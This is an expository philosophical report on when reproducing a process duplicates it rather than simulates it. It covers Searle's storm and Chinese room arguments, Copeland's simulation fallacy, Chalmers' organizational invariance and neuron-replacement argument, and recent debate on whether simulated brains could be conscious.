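# Criteria for When Reproducing a Process Duplicates It Rather Than Simulates It

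## Simulating, modelling, emulating and duplicating a process

A reproduction of a process may describe the process, or it may be another instance of it. Philosophers usually call the first *simulation* and the second *duplication*. They agree on the easy examples but disagree about what a reproduction must share with its original to count as a duplicate.

A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores numbers for the pressure, temperature and wind in each. A program updates the numbers step by step, and a forecaster uses them to predict that rain will reach the coast by noon. The program does this without moving any air or producing any rain.

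An artificial heart contains no muscle, but it pumps blood and can keep a patient alive.

The third case is a loop of wire with a coil, a capacitor (a component that stores electric charge) and a little resistance. When the capacitor is charged and the loop is closed, the charge swings back and forth and dies away in the same pattern as a weight bobbing on a spring. Unlike the weather model, the circuit calculates nothing, and the charge in it really does swing. But nothing in the circuit stretches, and it can't hold up a weight. It is much less obvious here than in the other two cases whether the spring's process has been reproduced or only represented.

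### The words

A *model* is anything that stands in for something else so that people can study it, such as a set of equations, a scale replica or a diagram. To *simulate* a process is to represent its states and changes so that someone can read them off, as the weather model does, without thereby producing an instance of the process. To *duplicate* a process is to produce another real instance of the same kind of process. Engineers use *emulate* to mean reproducing a system's dynamics in the physical behaviour of another device. The coil-and-capacitor loop emulates the spring, and calling it an emulation leaves open whether it is also a duplicate. A system *realizes* an organization when it has that organization because of its own physical states and the way they cause one another, regardless of how an observer labels them.

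Authors use these terms inconsistently. In *Will AI Succeed?*, the computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport (2022) writes of synthesizing intelligence and defines the verb as "duplicate or, if you prefer, simulate". Leaving that choice open is harmless for most purposes, but this report is about the difference between the two.

*On the Verisimilitude of Artificial Intelligence* (Gonzales and Vergauwen, 2005) argues that a successful simulation has to resemble its target but need not duplicate it. For example, a flood model would be no more useful to a forecaster if it produced a real flood.

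The philosopher John Haugeland drew a comparison with gemstones in his book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). A simulated diamond is another material that looks like diamond, such as cubic zirconia, while a synthetic diamond is real diamond made in a laboratory. Rapaport explains that a synthetic diamond has the physical and chemical properties of diamond and differs only in where it came from. GIA, the gemological institute, makes the same distinction, listing synthetic stones separately from imitation materials among the products that shops may sell alongside natural diamonds.

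The comparison shows that "artificial" does not mean "fake", but it misleads in two ways. First, jewellers and forecasters use "simulated" in different senses. Cubic zirconia imitates diamond without representing its states, whereas a forecaster's simulation represents the states of the weather. Second, diamond is a material, defined by its composition of carbon atoms in a certain crystal lattice, so a duplicate has to consist of the same material. It is far from clear that the same holds for processes such as pumping or signalling.

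David Poole and Alan Mackworth give a better example for processes in *Artificial and Natural Intelligence*, a section of their textbook on AI. They separate the question of whether something is real or fake from whether it is natural or artificial, so a tsunami's origin doesn't determine whether it is real. People could set off a bomb in the ocean and make a tsunami that was artificial but real. A tsunami made with computer graphics would be artificial and fake, and a mirage that looked like a tsunami would be natural but fake.

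### A narrower and a wider sense of duplication

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish four relations where people ordinarily distinguish only one or two. They discuss whether a simulated brain could be conscious, but their definitions do not depend on that question and can be illustrated with a turnstile. The turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a person pushing through locks it again.

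*External simulation* occurs when an observer interprets the states of one system as representing the states of another. In a climate model, for example, someone takes the variables to represent pressure, temperature and velocity. The relation depends on the observer's conventions, so a column of ones and zeros in a notebook could externally simulate the turnstile under one convention and record which nights it rained under another.

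*Implementation* requires more. A system's physical states must correspond to the states of an abstract computation, so that whenever the computation would go from one state to the next, the physical system does too. The correspondence must hold across all the inputs and disturbances for which the computation is defined. This excludes what Kanai and Ma call a cheap trick, which is to record one run of almost any object and then devise a code that makes it fit the computation. A real turnstile meets this requirement because its bolt would respond correctly to sequences of coins and pushes that nobody has tried.

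*Intrinsic realization* also requires that the states in the correspondence be the system's own, meaning that the differences between them affect what the system does next, as the position of the bolt does. Groupings that exist only in someone's code do not qualify. Intrinsic realization is close to realization as defined earlier.

For Kanai and Ma, *duplication* reproduces both the relevant organization and the physical constitution of the original, "at the level of description in question". A second steel turnstile duplicates the first, while an electronic gate with a light beam and a sliding door may realize the same two-state structure without duplicating the turnstile. On their view, if consciousness is a matter of computation at all, it requires realization, so external simulation is insufficient and duplication is unnecessary.

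John Searle, the philosopher who did most to popularize the contrast between simulation and duplication, did not require a duplicate to be made of the same material as the original. He counted the artificial heart as duplicating the causal powers of real hearts to pump blood, whether or not it was made of muscle. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he also denied ever holding that a computer could not be conscious because it consisted of transistors instead of neurons. He required such a system to have the relevant causal powers. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a device and still disagree about whether it is a "duplicate" because one of them defines the word to require the same material.

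Under the clause about the level of description, an artificial heart might share a natural heart's constitution if the heart is described coarsely enough, as a chamber with valves and something that squeezes. But Kanai and Ma's own example uses a finer description. They write that a duplicate of a brain would reproduce its biological or microphysical organization.

In what follows, "duplicate" is used in Searle's wider sense, which means to produce another real instance of the same kind of process, in any material. The narrower sense would decide most of the interesting cases by definition. It would exclude an artificial heart, for example, regardless of what the heart did. The wider sense still excludes many things, such as a program that keeps a locked-or-unlocked variable in memory and draws a gate on a screen. The program may realize the two-state structure of the turnstile, but it doesn't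 let anyone into the station. The electronic gate lets people in, so it duplicates what the turnstile does.

### Duplicating what?

The communication scholar Ned O'Gorman objected to Searle's use of the heart as an example in *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an essay for The Hedgehog Review. He argued that an artificial heart cannot skip a beat in terror, grow stronger with exercise, weaken with poor nutrition, or be eaten and digested, though these are causal matters as much as pumping is. He concluded that an artificial heart duplicates a natural one only in some respects, and that duplication is therefore a poor measure of what is "really artificial". He proposed instead a continuum with concepts at one end, models in the middle and duplications at the other end.

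His examples are good, but they do not imply a continuum, because each of his questions is about a different process. The artificial heart duplicates the pumping of blood but not muscle contraction, because it lacks the protein filaments that slide past one another inside cells and shorten the tissue. Neither answer is a matter of degree. The examples show that "this device duplicates a heart" is an incomplete statement, like "Lyon is north". It needs a *target kind*, which is the kind of process against which duplication is judged. Even the fake diamond duplicates something if the kind is broad enough, since it really does bend and scatter light.

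*The Chinese Room Argument*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Searle's best-known argument, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It discusses whether artificial hearts are simulations of hearts or functional duplicates in different materials, and whether people with artificial limbs walk or simulate walking. It concludes that if the properties that make something a certain kind of thing are high-level, then anything with those properties is that kind of thing, however much its lower-level properties differ.

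The target kind of process must be fixed before the comparison, and the original must belong to that kind for reasons that have nothing to do with the copy. Otherwise, one could choose "producing figures that match the barometer" as the kind and count a weather model as a duplicate of the storm. Fixing the kind is easy for pumping, because physiologists long ago agreed on what a heart does for the body. It is harder for a process like neural signalling. One physiologist may mean the sending of timed electrical pulses from cell to cell, while another may include the chemicals that nerve cells release when the pulses arrive. A device could duplicate the signalling in one sense but not the other.

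### Four candidate criteria

Once the target kind is fixed, the remaining question is what a reproduction must share with the original to belong to that kind. Four answers are worth testing.

- Organization: a reproduction is a duplicate if its parts stand in the same pattern of causal relations as the parts of the original, whatever those parts consist of.
- Causal powers: a reproduction is a duplicate if it can bring about the relevant effects of the original in the relevant circumstances.
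- Quantities: a reproduction is a duplicate if the same physical quantities, such as pressure, voltage or chemical concentration, change in it as they change in the original.
- Equations: a reproduction is a duplicate if its own physical variables obey the same governing equations, the differential equations that state how the original's variables change over time.

David Chalmers is the best-known defender of the organization criterion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his principle is that a simulation of X can be an X when being an X depends only on functional organization. Searle's standard was causal powers. According to MIT's *Searle, Minds, Brains and Programs*, anyone trying to create a mind artificially would have to duplicate the causal powers of the human brain, and designing programs would not be enough.

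The criteria give different results for the spring circuit, which satisfies the equations criterion but fails the quantities criterion because charge is not position. The circuit also lacks the power to hold anything up.

### Equations, analog devices and nerve cells

A differential equation relates a quantity to its own rate of change. For a weight on a frictionless spring the equation is

m d²x/dt² = −kx

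where x is the distance of the weight from its resting place, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. On the left stands mass times acceleration, and on the right the pull of the spring, which grows with the distance and always points back towards the middle. The equation contains no list of positions. It gives a rule for getting from one moment to the next, and whoever knows where the weight is now and how fast it is moving can work out the rest.

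For the circuit, with its resistance neglected, the equation is

L d²q/dt² = −q/C

where q is the charge on the capacitor, L the inductance of the coil (its tendency to resist changes in current) and C the capacitance, the amount of charge the capacitor stores per volt. Charge has taken the place of distance, inductance that of mass, and 1/C that of stiffness. A one-kilogram weight on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre completes a swing in about 0.63 seconds. So does the charge in a circuit with an inductance of 1 henry and a capacitance of 0.01 farads. Engineers call such a circuit an *electrical analog* of the spring.

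The circuit is an *analog* device, meaning that a continuously varying physical quantity in it represents the variable in the equation. A *digital* device distinguishes only a few separate states, typically a high and a low voltage, and encodes numbers as strings of them. A digital computer can calculate the same spring's motion by *numerical simulation*. It stores a number for the position and one for the speed, calculates from the equation how much each will change in the next thousandth of a second, adds the changes, and starts again. Shorter steps generally give a better approximation. The circuit takes no steps, and its errors come from imperfect components and electrical noise.

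The distinction between analog and digital does not match the one between simulating and duplicating. People have used analog circuits purely to represent other things, for example by reading a voltage on a dial as the height of a tide, while an artificial heart with a digital controller pumps real blood.

The most important equation later in this report describes a nerve cell, or neuron. A neuron's outer membrane is a thin fatty film that ions (electrically charged atoms) can barely cross on their own, so charge collects on either side and the membrane behaves as a capacitor. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 65 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Sodium ions are more concentrated outside the cell and potassium ions inside. Proteins called ion channels form pores in the membrane. Many let through mainly one type of ion, and some open or close depending on the voltage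 across the membrane.

That dependence on voltage lets a neuron produce a *spike*, the brief electrical pulse with which most neurons signal. When input from other cells raises the voltage, sodium channels begin to open. Sodium flows in, and its positive charge raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels. Past a certain point this feedback sustains itself, and within about a millisecond the inside of the cell is positive. Then the sodium channels shut off, slower potassium channels open, potassium flows out, and the voltage drops back, usually dipping below its resting value before recovering. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre, and where the fibre meets other neurons, it typically triggers the release of a chemical that acts on them.

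The membrane equation does the bookkeeping for the charge:

C dV/dt = I − (sum of ionic currents)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacitance, and I is the current that an experimenter or other cells feed in. The voltage changes at a rate proportional to I minus the current that leaves through the channels. By convention, positive ions flowing out count as a positive ionic current, so sodium flowing in counts as negative, and subtracting it raises the voltage. With a typical membrane capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, a net inward current of 10 microamperes per square centimetre raises the voltage by 10 millivolts per millisecond.

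Each ionic current has a form of its own. For sodium it is

I_Na = g_Na (V − E_Na)

where g_Na measures how easily sodium can pass at that moment and E_Na is the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing on balance, roughly +50 millivolts. If g_Na were constant there would be no spike; the voltage would only drift towards a steady level, as it does in a leaky capacitor. In the model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the giant nerve fibre of the squid, further differential equations state how the sodium and potassium terms rise and fall with voltage and time, and with those in place the spike comes out of the mathematics.

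The membrane equation has no terms for fat or protein, so a circuit on a silicon chip can also follow it approximately. In such a circuit, transistors charge and discharge a capacitor with currents that depend on voltage in about the right way, and the capacitor's voltage rises and falls in spikes. A digital computer can calculate the same voltage curve without any voltage inside it following that curve.

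## The simulated storm and what it proves

Simulating a storm on a computer doesn't make the computer wet, and philosophers have mostly used this fact to argue about minds. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gave the best-known version of the argument against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer would literally understand language and have other mental states.

Searle's main argument was the Chinese room, not the storm. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book, written in English, for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. By following the rules, he gives answers that pass for a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

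Searle asks only afterwards why so many people had believed the opposite. He admits he doesn't know, but thinks the idea that a simulation could be the real thing should have looked suspicious from the start, because computers simulate many things besides minds. Nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to drench anyone. Nobody would try to get milk or sugar by simulating lactation or photosynthesis either.

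In "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain" (1978), Daniel Dennett considered a sceptic who objects that a program simulating pain would contain no more pain than a simulated hurricane contains wind. Dennett based his own conclusion on a different argument. He thought the everyday concept of pain combines beliefs that cannot all be true, so nothing a programmer built could satisfy all of them.

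### The argument in steps

Searle did not set out the storm argument formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Running a simulation of a storm does not produce a storm, and the same goes for fire, milk and sugar.
2. A computer running a program for understanding stories simulates understanding.
3. Therefore the computer does not understand the stories.

The conclusion doesn't follow until something connects storms with understanding. Two general claims might seem to do that, and they are easy to confuse.

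- *Never*: whatever X is, simulating X does not suffice for X.
- *Not always*: for some X, simulating X does not suffice for X.

The *never* claim would make the argument valid, since X could be understanding. But the examples of storms, fires and milk give the claim little support. People recognize all three by their physical make-up or effects, so they are a poor sample of everything a computer can simulate.

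A single computer that stays dry while simulating a storm is enough to show that reproducing the steps of a process does not *always* duplicate it. But the argument that a program can't understand needs the stronger claim that reproducing the steps *never* duplicates the process, because otherwise understanding might be one of the exceptions. The examples do refute the inference that a program must understand because it reproduces the steps of understanding, so anyone who claims that it does understand needs to give a further reason.

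Searle moved between the two claims. In 1980 he wrote that people who take a simulation for a duplicate make the same mistake whether the subject is "pain, love, cognition, fires, or rainstorms". He put cognition on the same list as rainstorms, but whether it belongs there is the question in dispute. He was more careful in a later passage, where he claimed only that if symbol manipulation can simulate a thinking system, it does not follow that thinking is symbol manipulation. This is the *not always* claim applied to thought.

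The *never* claim is also trivially true if simulating a process is defined as representing it without thereby producing an instance of it. But a device that represents X may still be an X for some other reason, even though representing X is not what makes it one. And if "simulation" means *mere* simulation, the second step of the argument assumes what Searle has to prove, that the story program does nothing more than represent. In what follows, a simulation of X is a running program that represents the states and changes of X, whether or not the program's running is also an instance of X.

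### Sums, chess moves and proofs

Hobbyists have written phone programs that simulate old pocket calculators. Some of these programs reproduce the contents of the original's memory step by step. A shopper who types 17 + 25 into one gets 42, and she would gain nothing by repeating the sum on the original machine. By contrast, a farmer who needs rain can get only a forecast from a simulated storm.

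Chess works in a similar way. Suppose a program simulates a particular grandmaster by calculating what she would play in each position. If the organizers of a match let the program take her seat, and it prints "knight takes bishop", her opponent loses a bishop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Turing described an early version of this case in 1948. He wrote about a chess program for a "paper machine", meaning a person who follows written instructions and need not know that the symbols are about chess. It is reasonable to doubt that such a person is playing chess, but much harder to doubt that the moves are chess moves, since they can win the game.

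Proof may be the clearest case of a simulation producing the real thing. If a program that simulates a mathematician prints a series of lines, and each line follows from the earlier ones by accepted rules, it has printed a proof. A reader who checks the lines learns that the theorem is true.

Addition, chess and proof are three counterexamples to the *never* claim, and one would be enough to refute it. The usual reply is that these activities are abstract or conventional, while storms are physical. The answer 42 is right because of a relation between numbers, which any suitable marks can express. Something counts as a chess move because of the rules and the players' agreement to count it, whereas rain wets the street without anyone's agreement. The same words, "knight takes bishop", printed on a commentator's laptop during the match would be a prediction and would not move the bishop.

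This is a good reply, but it replaces the *never* claim with a narrower one, that simulating a *physical* process is not enough to produce that process. The narrower claim fits the examples well. A computer that simulates a furnace does warm the room a little, but it would warm it just as much if it were simulating a refrigerator, because the heat comes from running the machine, not from what the program represents.

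Some philosophers would reject the calculator example. Fred Dretske held that adding machines do not literally add, and that people do the adding, using the machines. Searle granted that his desk adding machine had "calculating capacities" and denied only that it understood anything. But Dretske's view doesn't save the *never* claim. If the original calculator doesn't add, then the simulated one lacks nothing that the original had, and the shopper can use either in the same way.

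The reply distinguishes physical processes, for which simulation is not enough, from abstract or conventional ones, for which it may be. Neither this distinction nor the storm example settles which kind of process understanding is. Searle grouped understanding with lactation and photosynthesis, as a biological phenomenon that depends on the chemistry that produces it. His opponents grouped it with addition, arguing that brains and computers both process information, unlike fires and rainstorms, and that this processing is what matters about a mind.

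Searle answered the opponents with a dilemma. If "processing information" means what people do when they think about an arithmetic problem, which includes knowing what the numerals stand for, then the computer does not process information, because it does not know what its symbols stand for. If the phrase means only taking something in, transforming it and giving something out, then the computer does process information, but so do stomachs, thermostats and hurricanes, and outside observers decide what counts as input and output.

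The hurricane part of Searle's dilemma is weaker than it looks. An observer can interpret a particular hurricane as having calculated 17 + 25, but only by using a code devised after the event, which Kanai and Ma exclude. That code gives no answer for 17 + 26, whereas the calculator will show 43. The dilemma therefore overlooks a middle position, in which a system that processes information must be able to respond correctly to inputs it never received, but need not know what the symbols mean. Anyone who claims that this is enough for understanding needs a separate argument. Chalmers proposes one rule for sorting the cases, which is that a simulation of X can be an X when being an X depends only on organization.

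It may also be a mistake to classify the mind as a single item. Someone who adds 17 and 25 in her head gets a number, and she may also feel the effort of carrying the one. A program could clearly get the number, but that is no evidence either way about whether it would feel the effort.

### Copeland's simulation fallacy

The philosopher Jack Copeland turned the storm against Searle. Copeland (1993), in *The curious case of the Chinese gym*, took Searle's examples to show that the following pattern of argument is invalid:

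S is a simulation of X. X can do A. Therefore S can do A.

He named the pattern "Searle's Beastie", and in a 2002 paper he called it the simulation fallacy. Storms can wet people and simulated storms cannot, so the premises can be true and the conclusion false. Sometimes S does have the ability, as when a simulated calculator gives sums just as the original does. So the fact that S simulates something does not settle whether S shares its abilities.

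Copeland then observed that Searle had used the same pattern in reverse:

S is a simulation of X. S cannot do A. Therefore X cannot do A.

This reversed pattern is the contrapositive of the original, so they are either both valid or both invalid. Both fail if X can do A, S simulates X, and S cannot do A. The storm is such a case. By the reversed pattern, one would conclude that real storms never wet anybody because simulated ones don't.

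Searle used it in later work against connectionism, the approach to AI that builds networks of simple units which switch one another on and off through connections of varying strength. Copeland reconstructs one of Searle's arguments as follows. A conventional computer with unlimited time and memory can simulate any such network. A man following a rule book can simulate a conventional computer, so he can also simulate the network. Doing this does not enable him to understand Chinese. Therefore the network does not understand Chinese.

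The last step concludes that the original lacks something because a simulation of it does, which is as bad as the inference about real storms. Copeland also finds a second mistake, since the man is only one part of the simulation, and a whole can do things that its parts cannot. For example, a company may have sold pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner never has.

Searle's other argument replaces the man with a crowd, the "Chinese gym" of Copeland's title. A hall full of English speakers acts out the network, each playing one unit. In Copeland's more detailed version, the players pass one another green tokens when a connection helps switch a neighbouring unit on and red tokens when it helps keep the unit off, and the number of tokens gives the strength of the connection. Nobody in the hall knows Chinese, and Searle infers that neither the hall as a whole nor the network understands it. Copeland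 thinks many people will reject the idea that the hall could understand Chinese, and he doesn't try to persuade them otherwise. But even if the hall understands nothing, he sees no reason to conclude anything about the network it simulates.

Copeland does not accuse Searle's original Chinese room argument of the fallacy, because the man and his rule book are a symbol-manipulating system, not a simulation of one. He rejects the argument instead because it infers that the whole system doesn't understand from the fact that the man doesn't.

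A defender of Searle could also repair the argument about the network by drawing on Searle's wording, which was that the man does not understand Chinese *solely* by doing the computations. If a network understands Chinese solely because of the computation it performs, then anything that performs the same computation understands Chinese. The man performs it and does not understand Chinese, so the network does not understand Chinese solely because of its computation.

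This version avoids the simulation fallacy because it adds the missing link between the man and the network, though only to refute it. But its conclusion is more modest, since the network might still understand Chinese for some other reason, such as the way its units physically act on one another. The repaired argument also requires the man to perform the same computation as the network, and Copeland points out that networks need not work by manipulating symbols. If this one doesn't, the man may be getting its results by doing something else. The argument still has the problem about parts and wholes.

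The fallacy is just as tempting to Searle's opponents, who may argue that a program is conscious because it simulates a brain and brains are conscious. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that a computer gets wet when it simulates a storm.

### Is anything wet inside the simulation?

People who say that a simulated storm wets nothing are judging it from outside the computer. In a 1981 dialogue by Douglas Hofstadter, students in a coffeehouse argue about whether machines could think. When one of them brings up the simulated hurricane, another replies that whether it wets anything depends on where one looks from, and that if the program also simulated houses and people, the hurricane would batter and soak them.

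Kanai and Ma make the point about water more cautiously. They agree that simulated water is not a duplicate of H₂O and does not wet the computer. But it may still play the causal roles of water inside the simulated domain, so that a virtual body floats or sinks in it, salt dissolves, and a virtual skin registers cooling. They say that asking whether the computer is wet is asking about the wrong domain.

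One objection is that nothing inside the simulation is wet either. Wetness involves liquid clinging to a surface. The computer contains circuits in various electrical states, some of which a programmer has labelled "rain" and others "roof". When the program runs, the states labelled "roof" change, but no liquid touches anything. On this view, "the roof is wet inside the simulation" is like "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street", which is true in the story but doesn't mean that a detective lives in any actual house. The phrase "inside the simulation" wrongly suggests that there is a place where the missing water might be.

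The comparison with fiction is only partly fair. If someone forces the states labelled "rain" to zero in a running simulation, the machine's operation changes the states labelled "roof" accordingly. In a novel, crossing out the rain doesn't dry the characters' coats on the next page unless the author rewrites that page too. So the computer contains more than a description, because it has real states that affect one another in a pattern resembling the one among rain, roofs and gutters.

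Reproducing a storm's pattern of causes and effects in a computer doesn't make anything wet, because wetness isn't just a pattern of effects among states. The objection is therefore right about water, and Kanai and Ma can accept this. They can reply that consciousness may differ from wetness in this respect. If consciousness does consist in a pattern of causes and effects, the pattern in the computer could be a real instance of it rather than a fictional one.

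Hofstadter's version has the further difficulty that calling the hurricane real *for the simulated people* assumes that they can experience it. A weather model without people has no point of view from which anything could seem wet, and adding simulated people supplies one only if they can have experiences, which was the original question. The dialogue therefore gives no independent support to the idea of simulated minds. It does expose a weakness in the storm argument, because an observer who stays dry outside the computer learns something about water but very little about what a simulated person might feel.

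Rain and thought also differ in whether their effects can leave the computer. No cable can carry simulated rain into the room, but a screen can display an answer to a question, and a motor can turn a calculated movement into a real one. This doesn't show that the program understands the question. But although we can deny that a program is a storm because its effects stay inside the computer, we can't use the same reason to deny that a program thinks.

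### The storm in 2025 and 2026

The storm example is still regularly used. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who defends the view that consciousness depends on features of living bodies such as metabolism, has also compared simulated brains with simulated weather. He adds the necessary qualification that a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is a matter of computation. With that qualification, the comparison illustrates his view but doesn't support it, and he draws on biology for the support.

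Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, use the storm in a bolder argument against substrate independence, the claim that consciousness is a pattern that could run on any suitable material. They argue that this claim confuses simulation with instantiation, and that expecting a perfect simulation of a mind to become a mind is like expecting a simulated kidney to filter blood or a simulated storm to wet the computer. Taken alone, this repeats the *never* claim, and a defender of substrate independence can answer that minds may be more like sums than kidneys.

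Bekkers and Ciaunica base most of their case on another argument, that a subject of experience must actively keep itself distinct from its surroundings and that only autopoiesis can achieve this. An autopoietic system, such as a living cell, makes its own components out of raw matter and thereby produces its own boundary. A computer's parts are made for it and its power comes from a grid, so on their account its only boundary is the one people draw around it. They add that the criterion doesn't require any particular chemistry and that a synthetic system could meet it in principle, though they know of none that does.

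That account of subjects, if right, is enough to show that present computers are not conscious, and the simulated storm adds no independent support. The argument needs to defend its premise about self-production, which depends on a larger theory in which experience is fundamental and living bodies are how it appears from outside. Few defenders of substrate independence will accept that theory.

Kanai and Ma ask for this kind of premise. They accept the storm argument against a film of a brain, a static description of one, or a table of stored answers that an observer has decided to read as a mind, because none of these reproduces how a brain's parts affect one another. They reject the step from "this is a simulation" to "this is not conscious", because a system can represent a brain to an observer and also share the brain's causal organization. Anyone who denies that such a system is conscious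 has to name what it lacks, whether metabolism, an electromagnetic field or something else, and explain why consciousness requires it.

Their own positive result is also conditional. They prove that if consciousness depends only on a system's internal causal organization, then any system with the same organization has the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. The proof does not establish that consciousness depends only on organization, or that any existing computer has the organization of a brain.

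## When a simulation of a thing is that thing: properties that depend only on organization

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers proposed that a simulation of X is itself an X exactly when being an X is an *organizational invariant*, meaning a property that a system keeps as long as its parts go on affecting one another in the same pattern. The rule is meant to distinguish cases like a simulated calculator, which produces real sums, from cases like a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. His simplest example of an organizational invariant is a causal loop. If two things in the original system affect each other, a program that reproduces how they do so must have two states that affect each other, so it also contains a real causal loop.

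### Causal topology

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) calls the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts its *causal topology*. It leaves out what the parts are made of and how an effect travels from one part to the next. Describing it requires a list of the parts, a list of the states each part can be in, and a rule for each part that gives its next state from the current states of all the parts and any outside input.

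A house in winter with a thermostat, for example, has two parts, a room that is cold or warm and a heater that is on or off. If the room is cold now, the heater will be on at the next step, and if the room is warm, the heater will be off. If the heater is on now, the room will be warm at the next step, and if the heater is off, the room will be cold. Starting from a cold room with the heater off, the heater comes on, the room warms, the heater goes off, the room cools, and the cycle repeats. Two bits in a computer's memory can follow the same rules, and so can two people on neighbouring hills who raise and lower flags. All three systems have the same causal topology, although only the first heats a room.

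As with the turnstile, the rules must also cover cases that never come up. Searle had claimed that, under a suitable interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar. Chalmers replies that a system of 1,000 parts with ten states each has 10^1000 possible overall states, and every one of them must reliably lead to the right successor. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would meet this requirement at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). He accepts that everything implements some trivial computation, such as one with a single state, and that the computer on his desk implements many computations at once.

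### The replacement test

A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change to a system that preserves the system's causal topology. Chalmers allows moving the system, stretching it, replacing small parts with others that do the same local job, and replacing one kind of link with another, such as a mechanical link with an electrical one in a telephone exchange. Being a tube of toothpaste is not an organizational invariant, because squashing the tube into a ball or filling it with peanut butter removes that property without changing the causal topology.

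Digestion also fails the test. Chalmers imagines gradually replacing the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that affect one another in the same pattern. After a while, no food breaks down and the body gets no energy. Metal parts that still split starch into sugar would keep digestion going, but the test doesn't require them to do so. They only have to preserve the pattern of interaction, which doesn't include making sugar. A property counts as an invariant only if it survives every replacement that preserves the pattern.

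Flying depends on height, so an airplane moved to the ground is no longer flying, even if all its parts keep interacting as before. Storms need air moving at certain speeds, so nobody would call it a hurricane if, as Chalmers imagines, a large set of billiard balls slowly acted out the same interactions as a hurricane's parts.

The thermostat is a mixed case. The feedback loop survives in the two bits and the two flags, so being a feedback controller is an organizational invariant. Being a thermostat in the ordinary sense is not, because that requires regulating temperature. A property can depend on more than organization even if it tolerates almost any change of material. A thermostat can use a metal strip, a gas-filled bellows or an electronic sensor because they all respond to heat, but the flags don't.

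A simulated chess game is still a chess game, whereas a simulated storm is not a storm. Bottle caps can replace the pieces, computer memory the board, and programs the players, and it is still the same game as long as each position leads to the same replies. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes the difference to the fact that a simulation discards a system's material but keeps its mathematical relations.

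Even chess is an organizational invariant only of a system that includes the players, because the program alone doesn't contain their agreement to count its moves. Chalmers makes a similar exception for knowledge, which depends partly on the world outside the head. A woman who knows that it is raining stops knowing it if somebody moves her to a place where it is dry without changing her brain state.

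### A conditional answer

Like Kanai and Ma's proof, the principle is conditional, and it leaves open whether having a mind depends only on organization. Someone who thinks consciousness requires metabolism can accept the principle and still conclude that a simulated mind is not a mind.

Chalmers points out that wind and air are part of the notion of a hurricane, and that no physical ingredient is so obviously part of the notion of cognition. This removes a reason to think that minds are like hurricanes, but it doesn't show that they are not. Chalmers holds that belief, learning and perception are defined by what they do within a larger causal system, so any system with the same causal organization has them, provided its surroundings are suitable. He concedes that feeling pain is not just performing some role, so he needs a separate argument that systems with the same organization have the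 same conscious experiences.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives that argument at length. "Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. He supposes, in order to refute it, that a silicon copy of someone's brain could share its organization in enough detail to behave identically and yet have no experience at all. He calls this copy Robot. The argument then runs as follows:

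1. A series of small replacements leads from the person to Robot, and every system along the way has the same organization.
2. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades.
3. It does not vanish suddenly.
4. It does not fade, because a system in the middle would then be rational and attentive and still be wrong about nearly everything it was experiencing.
5. Therefore Robot has experience after all.

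A chip replaces one neuron, with tiny converters that take in electrical signals and ions and turn the chip's results back into electrical and chemical outputs. When a neighbouring neuron is also replaced, the two chips communicate digitally, with no chemistry between them. In the end, chemistry remains only where the system meets the body.

The main objection to this premise is that no chip could do a neuron's job, either because there isn't enough room for one that could or because what neurons do is not computable. Chalmers replies that a lack of room would be a technical accident, and that if neurons did something no chip could do, a silicon copy with the same organization could not exist, so a principle about systems that share an organization would be unaffected. This is correct, but the principle would then not apply to any silicon device. He gives a better answer in *The Conscious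 Mind*, where he argues that background noise already limits the precision a brain can rely on. A chip needs to match a neuron only to within that noise.

One objection to the choice between vanishing and fading is that it relies on a slippery slope, like the argument that one grain of sand must be a heap because removing a grain never turns a heap into something else. The heap argument works by ignoring the vague cases in the middle. Chalmers accepts that there may be such cases, and asks what it would be like to be a system in that middle range.

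Chalmers argues against sudden disappearance by noting that it would let a whole field of experience disappear and return when a single neuron is swapped for its chip and back. At a finer scale, swapping a few molecules could have the same effect. One objection is that nature has tipping points, where a small cause makes a large difference. Chalmers answers that even there the effect varies continuously with the cause, however steeply, so there are intermediate cases, and these raise the question of fading again.

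The argument then depends on the halfway system, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his headache, exactly as the original person would. But if experience fades, he is really seeing a tepid pink, hearing a distant rumble and feeling the mildest twinge. Although he reasons normally, he will never discover that his experiences don't match his descriptions of them.

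Searle thought the subject of such an operation might notice. He imagined a patient who realizes that he is going blind, wants to cry out, and hears his own voice reporting a red object. Chalmers replies convincingly that the patient's remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done anyway, so the brain can't have formed the new belief "I'm going blind". Citing real patients who deny being blind doesn't help much either, because their capacity to form beliefs is damaged and Joe's is not.

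A more serious objection is that we believe rational, attentive people are roughly right about their own experience only because we have observed this in people whose brains are made entirely of neurons. Someone who thinks that neurons matter to experience has a reason to expect the rule to fail in a brain that is half silicon. Chalmers replies that this would separate consciousness from thought in a way we have never seen, but we have had no half-silicon people like Joe to observe.

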